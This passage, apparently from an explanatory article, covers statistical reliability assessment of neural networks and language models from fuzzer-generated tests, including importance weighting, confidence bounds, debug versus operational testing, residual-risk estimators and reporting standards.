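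The classifier's error rate is not 30%, and it is not 9% either. To work out what the 900 failures add to the error rate, the tester needs two facts that the fuzzer can't supply. Suppose all 900 are dark, blurred photographs. If such photographs make up 0.1% of real use and the classifier fails on half of them, they add

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points. A classifier that gets 2% of its other inputs wrong would have a total error rate of about 2.05%. Even a perfect repair for dark, blurred photographs would therefore barely change its overall accuracy.

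The figure of one half has to come from dark, blurred photographs that users really took. The fuzzer's own tests can't provide it, because the fuzzer kept moving toward images that failed. The same 900 failures are compatible with very different effects on the error rate:

| Share of real use | Share of those inputs that fail | Added to the error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50% | 0.0005 |
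| 0.1% | 5% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 |

Even a small increase in the error rate can matter. If a service handles ten million photographs a day, an increase of 0.05 percentage points would add 5,000 mistakes a day. The formula also gives every failure equal weight. If some failures are dangerous, a tester can calculate a separate rate for them, or multiply each term by the harm that kind of failure causes.

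### Correcting for the choice of tests

Testers don't have to test each kind of input as often as it occurs. They can test a rare kind more often and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance weighting. For n tests x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the input occurs in use, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator produces it.

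Suppose 1% of real images are foggy, and a network fails on 20% of foggy images and 1% of clear ones. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.19%. If a generator makes half its images foggy and half clear, 10,000 tests would produce about 1,000 foggy failures and 50 clear ones, a failure rate of 10.5%. Dividing each kind's share of real images by its share of the tests gives a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for each foggy failure and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for each clear one. The weighted total is 1,000 × 0.02 + 50 × 1.98 = 119, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of 1.19%.

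Now suppose the generator adapts. After 2,000 tests it notices that fog causes more failures, and it draws 90% of the remaining 8,000 images from fog. It ends up with about 1,640 foggy failures and 18 clear ones. With the original weights, the estimate is

(1,640 × 0.02 + 18 × 1.98) / 10,000 = 0.68%

which is little more than half the true rate.

In this simple case, the tester can correct the estimate by using new weights for the last 8,000 tests. A real fuzzer changes its probabilities almost continuously. For example, each failure in Zhang and Sui's loop raises the chance of similar inputs. To find q for a single image, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of mutations that could have produced it. The fuzzer also moves toward the particular foggy images that fail, so the failure rate among its foggy tests rises above 20%, and weighting by weather doesn't correct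 for that.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they search more closely around places where they have already found a species. They correct for it with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to finds that were more likely to enter the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this method and proposes developing similar corrections for test generators. But weighting cannot correct for inputs that a generator never produces, such as images of cats in snow when every seed image shows a cat indoors.

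### Random samples from real use

The simplest way to estimate a network's failure rate is to draw inputs at random from real use, label them and count the mistakes. If a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 photographs sampled this way wrong, its failure rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%.

A sample with no failures also sets a limit. If the true failure rate is r, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

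(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, a sample without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. So n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 clean tests put it below 0.1%, and showing that a system fails less than once in a million inputs takes about three million clean tests.

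Random sampling is a poor way to discover rare failures. A sample of 3,000 photographs would contain about three of the dark, blurred ones from the worked example, and there is a 22% chance that the classifier would classify all of them correctly. The fuzzer found 900 failures of this kind.

The 3/n rule also requires independent tests, and repeated runs on the same input are not independent. Tunctürk and colleagues tested language models that read the official hazard statements for chemicals, submitting each of nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. Treating every run as an independent test, they put its failure rate at 3.6% at most. When they counted substances instead, the upper estimate rose to 33.5%. They chose the nine substances by convenience, so even the more cautious figure may not apply to the substances a user would look up.

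Even a low failure rate adds up over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. A system that fails on 0.05% of tasks has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a failure. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

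### Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability

Software engineers argued about these two purposes long before neural network fuzzing existed. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared "debug testing", which looks for inputs likely to fail, with "operational testing", which draws inputs from the operational profile. Most developers trusted debug testing. Supporters of the Cleanroom method argued for dropping debug testing because operational testing tends to find the failures that users would meet most often. Frankl and colleagues asked which approach leaves a program more reliable once developers have fixed everything the tests found.

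In their model, a program has several failure regions, which are groups of failing inputs that a single fix removes. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the probability that a debug test does. After T tests and the resulting fixes, the expected failure rate is

- Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ with debug testing
- Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ with operational testing

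Debug testing does better if its detection rate is higher for every region. If it is higher only for regions that users rarely reach, the tester may find and fix one failure after another with almost no benefit to users, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

In one example, a program has a large failure region with a failure rate of 1% and five small ones with 0.1% each, so it fails 1.5% of the time. The goal is to reduce the program's failure rate to 1% with six tests. The debug tester divides the inputs into six groups, one for each region, and runs one test in each group. Each of the five tests aimed at a small region has a 50% chance of hitting it, but the test aimed at the large region has only a 1% chance.

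| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 97% | 9% |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 1.24% | 1.44% |

The debug tester almost always finds something but has a smaller chance of reaching the goal, even though debug testing leaves the program slightly more reliable on average. Which method is better can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, debug testing is ahead after 400 tests and the two methods are level at about 1,318. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has cut the failure rate to 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for debug testing.

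Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure and that each fix removes one failure region without causing new failures. Retraining a network can cause new failures, so its developers have to measure the failure rate again after every repair. But the main conclusion still applies to networks, which is that debug testing may improve reliability but can't demonstrate how reliable the result is.

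A generator that favors likely inputs doesn't remove this limitation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that existing tools of this kind still try to find as many failures as possible. They also mention work by Guerriero and colleagues that combines finding failures with estimating accuracy. Guerriero and colleagues use extra information to predict which inputs a network is likely to misclassify, and choose their sample so that the accuracy estimate stays unbiased.

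### What a fuzzer has yet to find

A fuzzer that has run for a week without finding a bug might find one in the next minute. Residual risk is the probability that the next generated input reveals a bug. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they estimate the chance that the next input reaches new code and use that as an upper limit.

The usual estimate, called Good-Turing, divides the number of pieces of code that exactly one input has reached by the number of inputs run. If many pieces have been reached only once, others probably haven't been reached yet. The method assumes that the chance of reaching each piece stays roughly fixed. According to *STADS* (2018), which treats fuzzing like the discovery of new species, a fuzzer's adaptation distorts such estimates most at the start of a run.

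A fuzzer that learns from coverage becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that estimators that ignore this change substantially understate the residual risk. An engineer who trusts them may stop the fuzzer when it needs to run orders of magnitude longer. They propose estimators that account for the change.

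Good-Turing can also overstate the risk. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which, after 99 runs, only one run has reached each of four pieces of code, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used part of the program and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one piece no other run reached. There are three, so their estimate is 0.03. On real programs, a tester who used Good-Turing to decide when to stop would waste about seven times as much time as one who used their method.

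Researchers are still looking for a reliable sign that adaptation has stopped mattering. One proposal is to wait until the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without coverage feedback and using artificial programs whose reachable code is known.

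All these estimates describe the next input from the fuzzer rather than the next input from a user. They are also hard to apply to a neural network. In tests on traffic signs, Zhang and Sui's fuzzers could still find failures after they had covered every neuron, when the chance of covering a new one was zero.

### Combining local tests with an operational profile

Some researchers have tried to turn tests around individual inputs into an estimate of reliability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, do this in four steps:

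1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Use a dataset to estimate the probability that an input in use falls in each cell.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and measure how often the network gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, and add up the results.

The table compares the outcome with the ordinary test error and with an unweighted average over the cells. The first three datasets consist of points in a square, each with one of two labels.

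| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, from a public challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting can raise or lower the estimate. In the public challenge, many inputs fall near the border between the labels, where the network makes most of its mistakes, so weighting raises the estimate. For handwritten digits, it cuts the estimate by about two thirds.

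These figures depend on strong assumptions. Zhao and colleagues assume that the dataset reflects real use, although developers often collect equal numbers of images for every class. If a cell contains no labeled data, they take as correct the label that the network gives most often there, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. They also treat all inputs within a small region as equally likely. For photographs, this means random changes to the pixels, which cameras rarely produce, so the 23.44% is probably a poor estimate of what users would experience. Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, they compressed the images in the two image datasets and tested only the most probable cells, without estimating the uncertainty.

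Zhao's 2026 article applies the same idea to language models. The profile gives the probability of each task, and a second distribution gives the probability of each way of wording it. Suppose 90% of users word a question in a way that the model gets wrong 1% of the time, and 10% use a wording that it gets wrong 30% of the time. The failure rate for that question is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.9%. A test generator might find the second wording, but it can't measure how many people use it.

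Zhao also gives an example of a complete reliability claim. A company would accept a customer-support model for a specified group of customers only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5%. If conversations are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, 119 randomly chosen conversations without a serious failure would be enough. In practice, judges make mistakes and conversations can share causes of failure, so the company would need more evidence. Zhao proposes this approach as a research program and doesn't claim to have validated it.

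### Claims that generated tests can support

Generated tests can establish some things without an operational profile, the simplest being that a failure exists. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that a network reads every legible digit correctly, or that an agent never deletes files without permission.

Generated tests can also show how badly a network can perform within stated limits. In the running example, moving x2 by 0.21, to the input (0.8, 0.51), is enough to change the label. A search can miss a smaller move that also changes the label, and only a proof can rule one out.

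A third use is to check whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. Developers should save the tests that the old version passed as well as those it failed. If they save only the failures, almost any new version will look better. A test that the old version passed and the new one fails is a useful warning, though with a language model, developers may need to run the test several times to rule out chance. They should also run a fresh search on the new version, because it may have different weaknesses.

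Tests built to fool one model put it at an unfair disadvantage when it is compared with another. Nakkiran's images, for example, nearly always fooled the network he built them for but almost never fooled a newly trained one. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate search against each model, starting from the same seeds, which should be inputs that both models handle correctly. Both searches should also have the same limits on mutations and the same checks by people who don't know which model produced the failure.

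The search budget also has to be the same for each model. Zhang and Sui gave their tools equal time, which is reasonable for comparing tools because speed is part of a tool's quality. But when comparing models, equal time penalizes the faster one. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of generated inputs, but one processes 400 inputs a second and the other 100. In an hour, the faster model would have 14,400 reported failures and the slower one 3,600. Testing both models on an equal number of inputs per seed avoids this.

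Even a fair comparison only shows which model is harder to fool with that kind of search. That model can be less accurate on ordinary photographs, as Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was, so a company choosing between two models also needs their error rates on ordinary inputs.

### What to report

In their survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues found that researchers evaluate their methods in many different ways, and they call for more standard evaluation. For readers to be able to interpret a set of generated failures, its publishers should disclose:

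- **The system:** the exact version of the model, along with any prompts, filters and settings that affect its output.
- **The seeds:** where they came from, how many there were, and how many the testers left out because the model already got them wrong.
- **The search:** the allowed mutations, the limits on them, the time and number of inputs used, and how much the results varied between repeated runs.
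- **The oracle:** the rule, model or person that decided what counted as a failure.
- **The counts at each stage:** tests run, failures reported, failures checked, valid inputs, labels kept and failures confirmed. In the worked example, these would include 10,000 tests, 3,000 reports and 900 confirmed failures.
- **The human check:** how the testers chose which failures to check, how many people judged each one, how often they agreed, and how they judged unaltered seeds.
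- **The spread of failures:** how many seeds led to at least one confirmed failure, and how many groups of similar failures there were.
- **Ordinary performance:** the error rate on a random sample of ordinary inputs, with its uncertainty, before and after any repair.
- **Frequency in use:** how often such inputs occur and what that estimate is based on, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it.
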